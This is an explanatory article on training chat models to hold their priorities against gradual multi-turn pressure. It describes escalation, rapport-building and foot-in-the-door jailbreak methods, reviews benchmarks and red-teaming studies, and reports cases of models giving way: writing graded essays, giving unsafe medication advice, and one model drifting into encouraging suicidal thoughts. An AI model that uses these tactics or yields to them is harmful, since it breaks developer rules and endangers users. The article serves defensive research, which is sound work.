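# Training language models to hold their priorities against gradual pressure over many turns

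## What gradual pressure is and how models are trained against it

Developers train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests and to put some instructions ahead of others. A model that follows this training when a user makes a direct request may still grant the same request late in a long conversation, after the user has been friendly, won small concessions and asked for slightly more each time. Gradual pressure is an attempt, over several turns, to make a model act against a priority that it would keep if asked directly. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Training against gradual pressure means putting a model through such conversations and reinforcing the replies that keep the priority, preferably without making the model overly cautious in long conversations generally.

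The problem starts with how a chat model works. Nothing passes from one reply to the next except text. Before each reply the software hands the model the history, which is everything that the user and the model have written so far, and the model computes its next reply from that. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that run over several turns, write this as

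$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $H_{t-1}$ holds all earlier messages and replies. The model's own words sit in $H_{t-1}$ beside the user's. A concession at turn 5 is therefore part of the input at turn 6. By the time the real request arrives, Zhang and colleagues argue, the model may have accepted part of the user's framing or produced material that makes a refusal less likely, while many safety mechanisms work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly. That is a plausible account, though their experiments compare attacks and do not look inside the model for the cause.

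### Three kinds of pressure, and a student with an essay due

Escalation is gradual pressure in which each request goes slightly further than the last. For example, a teenager with a ten o'clock curfew asks for half past ten, a week later for eleven, and by the end of term is coming home at one. In rapport-building, a person uses a friendly relationship to get a request granted, as when a regular who knows the barman's name and his children's names asks for a drink after closing time. In incremental commitment, a person uses an earlier concession as the argument for a further one. Someone who has persuaded a colleague to proofread one page of a report might say that they may as well do the other thirty. People who apply pressure freely combine all three.

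Suppose a school gives its tutoring assistant one firm instruction not to write work that a teacher will grade. A student has to hand in an essay on the causes of the French Revolution. The assistant would decline if the student opened by asking for the essay. Instead, the student asks for an explanation of the monarchy's debts at turn 1, a ranking of the causes by importance at turn 2, some sample thesis statements at turn 3, and an outline at turn 4. By turn 5, the student has thanked the assistant several times, calls it the first tutor to make history clear, and asks for one opening sentence as a model. At turn 6, the student asks for the rest of that paragraph. At turn 7, the student remarks that the assistant has already written the first paragraph and asks for the next two to match it, and at turn 8 asks it to join everything into a finished essay. The requests escalate throughout,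 rapport adds pressure around turn 5, and the student uses incremental commitment most plainly at turn 7.

An equally long session on the same essay can be proper. This student also begins with the monarchy's debts and the ranking of causes, but at turn 3 proposes a thesis and asks whether anyone could argue against it. The student then pastes in an outline at turn 4, a first paragraph at turn 5, a revision of it at turn 6 and two more paragraphs at turn 7. At turn 8 the student shares the complete draft and asks where the evidence is thin. By the end, both histories contain a nearly complete essay and eight turns of increasingly specific requests, but in this one the student wrote the sentences. This second session is a matched harmless conversation, meaning one that resembles the pressured conversation in topic, length and course but has a legitimate aim. A model that refuses this student,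 lectures them about cheating or questions their motives shows unwarranted suspicion, the main side effect of training against gradual pressure.

The example is close to real practice. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the company's written rules for model behaviour, includes a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it to give hints rather than full solutions to a student of about fourteen. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) tests tutoring models against simulated students who press for the answer throughout a dialogue, and proposes a specially trained adversarial student as the core of a standard benchmark.

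### A priority is not a fact

A priority here is a rule about which of two conflicting actions a model should put first. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such ordering, the "Chain of Command", which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, the developer who builds a product on the model, and the user conflict. In the tutor's case, the developer's instructions outrank the student's. Refusing to help with a weapon, however politely the user asks, is also a priority, and most published training work is about harmful requests of that kind. Much less of it concerns a model's wider ranking of values and instructions. The tutor's rule belongs to this wider ranking, since an essay on the French Revolution harms nobody.

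Holding a priority differs from holding a factual answer. If the student insists over many turns that the Revolution began in 1799 and the assistant eventually agrees, the failure is sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. The date can be checked, and a good historical source should change the model's answer if it is wrong. No source about 1789 bears on whether the assistant should write the essay, but a new instruction from the school could properly change that, as could good grounds for thinking that no teacher will grade the work. The same assistant could hold to the correct date for eight turns and still write the essay, so testing whether a model holds to facts gives little evidence of whether it holds to its priorities, and vice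 versa.

### The basic training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect conversation histories, attach the reply they want to each, and adjust the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) gathered 7,881 short dialogues in which somebody says something offensive, the other party objects, and a crowdworker supplies a gracious answer to the objection. Models fine-tuned on these dialogues apologised in about 90% of replies to such objections, compared with 19.2% for the most apologetic model without this training. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the wrong lesson. To preserve general conversation, the researchers mixed in ordinary chat, which in one variant came with short character descriptions that the apology dialogues lacked. The resulting model used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies in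 general conversation, and only 40% of those apologies fitted the context, because it had learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologise. Length could become a cue in the same way if all the long conversations in a training set involved pressure and all the harmless ones were short.

Preference optimisation uses two replies to the same history, one preferred and one rejected. For the tutor at turn 6, the preferred reply might offer to comment on a paragraph that the student drafts, and the rejected one would be the paragraph itself. The commonest version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from work by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023. For a history $h$ (including the latest user message), a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

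$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid h)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered a reply, and the bracket is the preferred reply's lead over the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that lead into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a given lead counts. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69; it falls towards zero as the lead grows. Only the lead matters, so the loss can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely,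 provided that the rejected one drops faster.

This training deals with conversations only if $h$ includes earlier turns. *TRACE* (2026) compares methods that are each trained on 400 pairs, in which $h$ is a single harmful request and the preferred replies are refusals with a median length of 14 words. In *MUSE* (2025), $h$ is a full dialogue history plus the latest request. The rejected reply is the unsafe one the model actually gave, and the preferred reply is a safer rewrite the model produced on reflection.

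In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For example, the tutor might write eight different replies to the request at turn 6 and get a point for each one that leaves the writing to the student. Conversations whose replies come from the current target model are called on-policy, and they let the model train on the mistakes it really makes. But if the reward only penalises finished prose, an assistant that refuses every question about the essay gets a perfect score, even with the student who wrote every word.

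### Who plays whom, and what a success rate measures

Training and testing usually involve three roles. The target model is meant to learn to resist pressure. A simulated user, which is also a language model, plays either a person applying pressure or a harmless person. In the running example, it would receive the student's hidden goal and write the student's messages. A judge model reads the target model's replies and scores them, for instance as safe or unsafe. Humans can replace the simulated user and the judge, but at much greater cost.

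Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of pressured conversations in which a stated judge scores the target model as giving way. The rate depends on what the judge counts as giving way. A judge instructed to count any substantive contribution to graded work would mark the tutor as failing at turn 4, when it supplied an outline, while one that looks for finished prose would not mark a failure until turn 5 or 6. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking models and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. It also compared eight judging methods on identical outputs from two Llama models. One classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer, while another reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found hardly any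 difference (4.2% and 5.0%), though she worked alone and used her own guideline.

Retries matter at least as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate normally counts the goals an attacker reached and ignores how many attempts it took. They examine a published comparison in which one method sampled 392 responses per request and the other sampled one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

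Zhang and colleagues measured how attack limits and judging rules affect the success rates of multi-turn attacks. They ran five automated attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original limits (up to 50 exchanges with the target) and then with tighter ones (at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts). They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table shows success rates in per cent against GPT-4o.

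| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Tight limits, own judge | Original limits, three judges agree | Tight limits, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Chain of Attack ranks first when each method is tested under its own settings but third under common settings, while Crescendo rises from fourth to first. Foot-In-The-Door's score drops 69 points when only the judge changes. The gap between a 20% result in one paper and a 60% result in another may therefore reflect only differences in limits and judges.

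Comparing a model before and after training, within one paper and with one judge, is safer but can still mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured failure rate as $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is about 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. These rates would result if the judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable replies from one system, against 76% and 16% for the other. Training against pressure changes how a model phrases its replies, so it can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's behaviour.

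### From goading to gradual pressure

The first large collections of hostile conversations with chatbots came from paid crowdworkers. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) asked workers to chat naturally with a bot over 14 turns while trying to goad it into saying something unsafe. (Later papers usually date the dataset to 2021.) The 5,784 dialogues contained 78,874 utterances from workers and bots. About 40% were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Xu and colleagues used the data to train classifiers that judge a message in its context. This made the systems safer, but Ung and colleagues noted a year later that people could still goad such models into offensive statements. For *LaMDA* (2022), Google gave crowdworkers a similar task over five to ten exchanges. It instructed them to provoke the model in every exchange, which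 produces a series of separate attempts more than a slow approach to one goal.

Safety training for the chat models that followed relied largely on single prompts, though exact proportions are hard to find. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) counted 144 open safety datasets up to December 2024. Of these, 112 were only for evaluation, and six held examples of good interactions made for training, including the collection of apologies by Ung and colleagues. The count does not separate single prompts from conversations, and it excludes companies' private data.

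Li, Han and colleagues (2024) made the weakness of this approach clear in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, to test four defences for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each person had 30 minutes per harmful request and as many turns as they liked. Against one defence, whose developers had reported no successful automated attacks, the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests. Against the other three, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Nearly 92% of their successes on these requests took more than one turn.

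Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates. Up to three people could try each request, and the human attacks differed from the automated ones both in who wrote them and in using conversations instead of single messages. They suggest that future work restrict human attackers to one turn. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the extra turns. Still, the result shows that a near-zero score on automated single-turn attacks does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks in conversation.

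Later work found a similar gap without human attackers. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested two small models that take images as well as text and had been trained on single exchanges. Both scored about 73 for safety on single prompts, but they scored 27 and 24 in multi-turn tests. The tests differ in more than length, so some of the drop may come from harder requests.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may at first point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. The user in that example isn't applying pressure, so length alone may explain some of the decline. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better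 recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that teaches the model to consider earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request, without overreacting in ordinary chats. On the company's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving danger to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

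## Finding out where a model gives way before training it

Before generating any training conversations, the developer needs to know when the model gives way and what caused it. Suppose the school's tutoring assistant has written the student's essay by turn 8. If it would have written the essay for anyone who asked twice, long training conversations full of rapport and small concessions will teach it little that a two-turn conversation could not. If it gave way only because its own paragraph from turn 6 was in the history, training should focus on turn 6. If any unrelated message at turn 7 would have had the same effect, the assistant never held the rule firmly, and persuasion had little to do with the failure.

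### How small risks add up

Let $h_t$ be the chance that the model gives way for the first time at turn $t$, given that it has held out until then. Statisticians call this the hazard. The chance that the model gives way somewhere in $T$ turns is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\;\ge\;1-(1-p)^T \quad\text{if } h_t\ge p \text{ at every turn.}$$

If $p$ is 2%, the cumulative chance is about 15% over the tutor's eight turns and about 64% over 50. To keep the 50-turn figure below 5%, a constant per-turn chance could be no more than about 0.1%, which is far too low to detect with a few hundred single replies.

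The calculation requires that the chance of failure at each turn never drop below $p$, however long the model has held out. It doesn't require the turns to be independent, since each $h_t$ already takes the earlier turns into account. The chance can drop below $p$ simply because conversations differ. Suppose one conversation in five touches a topic on which the model has a 10% chance of failing per turn, and the model never fails in the others. The overall failure rate at turn 1 is again 2%. After 50 turns, though, only about 20% of conversations have failed, because those on the weak topic mostly failed early and the rest never will. A developer in this case should train on the weak topic and needn't worry much about conversation length.

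Real conversations do differ in this way. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) followed models under sustained adversarial pressure and sorted the conversations by how much drift they had accumulated. In the quarter with the most drift, the median conversation lasted 4.2 rounds, while those with little drift mostly held for nearly the whole test of about eight. (Drift builds up during the conversation itself, so it may be a symptom of the coming failure as much as a cause.)

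*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) shows how inaccurate it can be to assume a constant failure rate. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one point and end the run, or wait, and a model that waited to the end received two points. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, the initial rate of taking the point was 6.2%. If that rate had held for all 20 steps, 72% of runs would have ended early, but only 17.6% did. The timing of failures also varied by model, with an early spike in GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody tries to persuade the model in this task, so the results are evidence that the failure rate per step changes over a long interaction, but little evidence of how it changes under pressure.

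The way to avoid guessing is to follow each conversation turn by turn. At each turn $k$, the tester divides the number of conversations that fail, $f_k$, by the number that had held until then, $m_k$. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share that survives the turn, and multiplying these shares gives the share still holding after turn $t$:

$$S_t=\Big(1-\frac{f_1}{m_1}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{f_2}{m_2}\Big)\cdots\Big(1-\frac{f_t}{m_t}\Big)$$

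The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patient survival, can estimate the share of conversations that have not yet failed at each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* applied it to ten-turn conversations, counting the first reply that scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 as a failure. Before the models were trained, this share often fell below half within the ten turns. The curve shows whether failures happen all at once or steadily, which a single success rate for the whole conversation does not show.

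### Early collapse or slow erosion

In one large recent test, models that gave in to pushback usually did so after the first push. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with their reasoning modes switched off. The user asked a question, let the model answer, and then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. In 2,453 conversations, the model had adopted the pushed answer by the end. It first did so after the first push in 84.0% of these conversations, after the second in 9.3% and after the third in 6.6%.

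In the 18,631 conversations where the model had not agreed at the outset, the hazard was roughly 11% at the first push, 1.4% at the second and 1% at the third. These figures are slightly low because they leave out models that agreed and later took it back. A developer who measured only the first push and compounded it would predict that 30% of conversations fail by the third, more than twice the 13.2% that ended in adoption. A hazard of 1% per push would still add up to about 40% over 50 pushes if it persisted, and three pushes can't show whether it does.

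Models can give way just as early when the request is harmful. For *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), doctors reviewed 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, declares an intention to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication guidance. The user then pursues the same aim from different angles in two fixed follow-ups. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% after the first follow-up and fell to 53.1% after the second.

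In 26.4% of conversations, the model failed when asked outright, so it never held the priority that gradual pressure is supposed to wear down. The 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply are more relevant. Of these, 1,789 (61.4%) later turned unsafe, 1,565 of them at the first follow-up. Among conversations that were still safe, 54% turned unsafe at the first follow-up and 17% at the second. The first reply was also a poor guide to which model would hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96% of its conversations that started safe later turned unsafe, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-4o labelled the replies. In a sample of 400 conversations, it found slightly fewer that turned unsafe than two doctors did, so the true rates may be a little higher.

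Two other studies found slower change. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o first diagnosed a case correctly and then received the same objection ten times. Bare disagreement changed its answer at some point in 22.7% of cases, with the first change at round 4.6 on average. For other kinds of objection, the average was between 4.5 and 6. A constant chance of about 2.5% per round would give the same overall rate, with an average first change a little after round 5, so these results are closer to the simple compounding calculation than to a collapse at the first push. They come from one older model and, for most kinds of objection, only 216 cases. Bare disagreement changed about 49 answers, and some other kinds changed about 20.

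*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, helps explain why the studies disagree. It had nine models judge texts, for instance as safe or unsafe, and then challenged their verdicts for ten turns. The models gave each text both a yes-or-no verdict and a rating from 1 to 5, and a rating change of two points or more usually counted as giving way. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed.

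| Challenge | Yes/no, turn 1 | Yes/no, turn 10 | Rating, turn 1 | Rating, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Invented consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| All four in rotation | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Arguments adapted by another model | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

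Yes-or-no verdicts mostly change on the first turn, while ratings shift gradually. Repeating a fixed challenge stops working after a few turns, but a persuader that adapts its arguments to the conversation keeps changing verdicts through turn 10. The paper's summary that yes-or-no verdicts tend to flip on the first turn or never is therefore too strong for adaptive pressure, where 24 of the 54.5 points came after the first turn. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline texts. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the fixed challenges was 5 to 13 points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective.

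The user in Yang and colleagues' study demands one complete answer, which the model either adopts or doesn't, and never adapts to the model's replies. That is the design in which one would expect early failure. A student who escalates from an outline to a finished essay is closer to the bottom right of the table, because the model can make many partial concessions along the way and the student chooses each request in light of the last reply. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence that models give way early under escalation. However, this comparison is across studies with different models and tasks. A direct test would press one model on one rule twice, once by repeating the full request and once in small steps.

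How often models give way also depends on the subject. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models adopted the answer the user pushed in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, 29.7% about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% about personal choices, such as a decision the user wants endorsed. Personal choices make up a large share of all adoptions, and at least 92% of each model's adoptions on them began at the first push. Agreeing with someone's personal choice breaks no rule, so much of the finding that models give way at the first push comes from cases where the model had no priority to hold. The closest thing to a priority in the study is neutrality on contested policies. Models abandoned it in 13.1% of conversations overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

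The right remedy can depend on why a model concedes. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles that they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles that they could not. When two of the models ran with maximum reasoning, their concessions on these puzzles fell to zero without any training in resistance. More reasoning helped less on personal choices, where GPT-5.6-Luna's rate of agreement fell only from 91.0% to 89.6%. It probably would not help a tutor that knows the rule but bends it for a friendly student.

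### Comparisons that isolate the pressure

A model that gives way after a pushy message might have changed its answer after any message. The control for this is a neutral extra turn, a message that asks for nothing and argues for nothing. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, built it into a study of 741 checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training. In one of their trials the user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so every checkpoint starts from the same commitment, and they run each case with both verdicts. The user then states an opinion, questions the verdict, or merely mentions having looked at the question again. The effect of an opposing opinion is

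$$S_{\mathrm{op}}=\tfrac12\sum_{r}\left[\mathrm{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\mathrm{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\right]$$

where $r$ is the verdict that the researchers planted and $\mathrm{flip}$ is the probability that the model's second verdict differs from it.

At the end of its first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 7B flipped from the planted verdict with probability 0.46 after the neutral message, and an opposing opinion added 0.24. Without the neutral turn, the researchers would have attributed the entire flip rate of about 0.70 to the user's opinion, although two-thirds of the flips needed no opinion. Training such a model to resist argument would address the smaller problem. The effect of the opinion itself then grew from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a new training stage whose data included instructions and answers.

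Finished models are steadier than this, but some instability remains. In *Jagged Judges*, trivial changes such as random characters in the instructions or a different order of arguments altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. A single challenge changed only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, barely more than trivial changes did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected by trivial changes of the nine models, at 2%, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure, so the pressure must have caused most of those changes. A developer has to measure both rates because they can differ this widely.

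Plain repetition is the second control, and it separates the effect of a tactic from the effect of asking again. Across Yang and colleagues' tasks, repeating the pushed answer without comment succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, fallacious arguments in 12.9% and emotional framing in 13.2%. When compared on the same model and question, fallacies succeeded 3.6 points less often than repetition, and emotional framing 3.2 points less often. A developer who filled a training set with elaborate appeals because of the 13% figures would be training against features that made the pressure no more effective in these tests.

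TAF-MED seems to contradict this, because the angle of its follow-ups mattered a great deal. Among conversations that began safely, 79.9% turned unsafe after a follow-up that asked what other people do, 75.5% after one framed as education, and only 21.5% after one about obtaining the drug. But Yang and colleagues put a new preface in front of an identical demand, while TAF-MED's follow-ups change the question itself, often into one that would be harmless from a user who had not announced a plan to treat themselves. A model that judges the latest message mostly in isolation would resist a new preface but fail when the question changes. Jamil and Schmitt point out that they did not randomise the angles independently of the medical content, so the gaps may partly reflect which medical conditions came with which follow-up. They also did not test repeating the original request, which would show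 how many of the 1,565 early collapses came from the new framing and how many from being asked again.

The third control resets the model's own earlier replies. To test for incremental commitment, the developer takes a conversation that failed, replaces the model's concessions with replies that keep the rule, and sends the final request again. For the tutor, an offer of comments replaces the paragraph at turn 6. If the assistant now declines at turn 7, the concession caused the failure. If it writes the paragraphs anyway, the cause lies in the student's messages or in the assistant's weak adherence to the rule. At turn 7 of the original conversation, the student points out that the assistant has already written a paragraph. The swap makes that remark false, so the tester has to remove it from both versions before comparing them. Jamil and Schmitt name the lack of a fixed safe first reply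 as a limitation of their study, because each model carried its own wording into the follow-ups. Huang and Cai's planted verdict solves that problem, but it tests the model on words that it might never have produced.

### How much of the history matters

A related method removes the user's earlier messages as well. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson took conversations in which an automated attacker had obtained a harmful reply, deleted messages from the beginning and ran the rest in a new conversation, where the model answered afresh. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that achieves about the same judge score as the full sequence. Over 111 successful five-turn attacks, it averaged 0.51 of the original number of messages, or about two and a half out of five. More than half of the two-turn attacks needed only the last message.

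In these attacks, much of what looks like gradual pressure is a short exchange preceded by messages that aren't needed to make the model fail. That is a reason to check whether a failure at turn 5 still happens when the conversation starts at turn 3 before treating it as a problem of long conversations. The figure is biased low, though, because each shorter sequence gives the model a new chance to fail and the method keeps the shortest one that works. Wei and colleagues also note that the deleted messages may have helped the attacker find the later ones. Half of five turns is still more than one, so their result doesn't support training on final messages alone. The experiments were limited to five turns, and conversations of dozens of turns or tens of thousands of tokens may behave differently.

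Text that nobody intended as pressure can also change a model's positions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer certain safety-related requests. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. The effect was sometimes small, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions on political topics after doing its own research. The debates covered questions on which models from different companies often disagree, and firmer positions would presumably change less.

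This is some of the closest evidence to a model's wider ranking of values, and it suggests that tests should measure actions as well as stated positions. Geng and colleagues measured both, for example by letting the model choose between tools that implied one stance or the other. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions, while GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated positions shifted early, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking the tutor at turn 8 whether it should write graded work would therefore be a poor substitute for asking it to write some. A change of position isn't always a failure, since a model should give way to a good argument.

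In some conversations the model seems to lose its usual character before anyone asks for anything improper. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models using their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. They averaged a model's activations while it answered as its normal assistant self, subtracted the average from when it played hundreds of other characters, and used the difference as a direction. Projecting a reply's activations onto that direction shows how assistant-like the model is at that point in the conversation. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while users' emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved them away.

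In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual persona turn by turn and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within their normal range along the direction that tracks this drift reduced it and its effects, without retraining. Persona drift looks like rapport-building, and a training set of escalating requests would mostly not cover it. A tester can distinguish the two by keeping the emotional conversation and removing the request that follows it. If the model's behaviour still deteriorates, the request was not the cause.

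Huang and Cai's work suggests that it is risky to diagnose one model and apply the results to its relatives. They recorded how strongly pressure moved each model on each of 240 questions, then tried to predict the pattern in a finished model from earlier or related ones. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from the model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its unpressured answers. Predicting from a sibling trained from the same base model by another route removed 19%. Two models can yield equally often but on different questions, so the conversations in which last year's model or a smaller version of the current one gave way may be the wrong ones to train on. Much of the pattern also formed during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the same methods that developers use to train against pressure, so they need to repeat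 the diagnosis after each round.

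## Generating the training conversations

Once the diagnosis has shown where a model gives in to pressure, the developer needs many conversations that reproduce those situations. Each one needs a believable user, a history in which pressure has already built up, and a point where a good reply differs from a bad one. Developers have obtained the user's side from paid people, fixed scripts, other language models and patterns in real conversations. Most of the evidence in this section is about harmful requests. The main exception is an Anthropic study of candour towards people who want agreement.

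### People and scripts

The 2024 collection Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) contains the successful attacks from the red-teaming experiment by Li and colleagues. It has 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. The attackers could read each answer and adjust their approach. Most were experienced, having tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They also labelled each conversation with its main tactic and added notes on their choices, so developers can see why they expected a message to work.

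That realism takes a lot of human time. A successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, not counting failed attempts or review. *MTSA* (2025), a method for training models against multi-turn attacks, rejects manual red-teaming at scale for the same reason.

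Human writers also cover only what they know. Li and colleagues' team had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to get results on that subject in half an hour, so the researchers lifted the limit and let them work for 240 hours in total. All of them were American or Canadian native English speakers with degrees, unlike many potential users, such as a fifteen-year-old who wants help with an essay. MHJ also includes tactics other than gradual pressure, such as disguised text and direct requests. Li and colleagues removed the models' replies before releasing the data, so only the human messages remain. A developer can send these messages to a new model and collect its answers, but each message after the first follows an answer from the original model that the new model may not give.

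Scripted conversations are among the easiest to produce. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) base their scripts on the foot-in-the-door principle, the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They had GPT-5 fill two five-message templates with 1,000 illegal activities and 500 kinds of offensive content. Each script opens with innocuous questions and ends with the harmful request under an innocent pretext. They used the scripts to test models, not to train them.

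Because every model receives identical messages, it is easy to test whether the earlier ones matter by sending the last one alone. On illegal activities, GPT-4o Mini complied with the last message in 33.5% of cases when it followed the earlier messages and in 0.7% when it came alone. The last message repeats the pretext, so it carries some of the pressure even alone. On offensive content, however, the five GPT models complied in 71% to 88% of cases without the earlier messages. Training conversations made from the offensive-content template would therefore mostly record failures that happen without any history. A developer who wants examples of gradual pressure should send each final message by itself and exclude any that the model still complies with.

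The main weakness of scripts is their lack of realism. The scripted user continues even if the model refuses at turn 2. The last message is also nearly six times as long as the first, and every conversation from a template follows the same five steps. A model trained on these conversations might learn to recognise the sequence, or just the long final message, much as Ung and colleagues' models learned to apologise when a character description was missing.

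### Models that plan the conversation

Using a language model as the attacker keeps some of the back-and-forth and removes most of the labour. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) made SafeMTData this way in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. They used the ActorBreaker attack, in which a model takes a harmful request and writes a short series of questions that approach it through people, books or institutions connected with the subject. They did this for 600 requests, and DeepSeek's chat model answered the questions. A judge found the first harmful answer in each conversation, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal. They count 1,680 training examples (they give 1,000 dialogues in an appendix) and mixed them with twice as much ordinary instruction data.

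Training on 500 of the examples reduced ActorBreaker's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 78% of test requests to 34%, and training on all 1,680 reduced it to 32%. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 77.9 before training to 75.5 with 500 examples and 73.3 with all 1,680. Its programming score fell from 58.5 to 55.5 and then to 52.4. Each of these results seems to come from a single training run, but they suggest that adding more conversations from the same generator soon stops helping.

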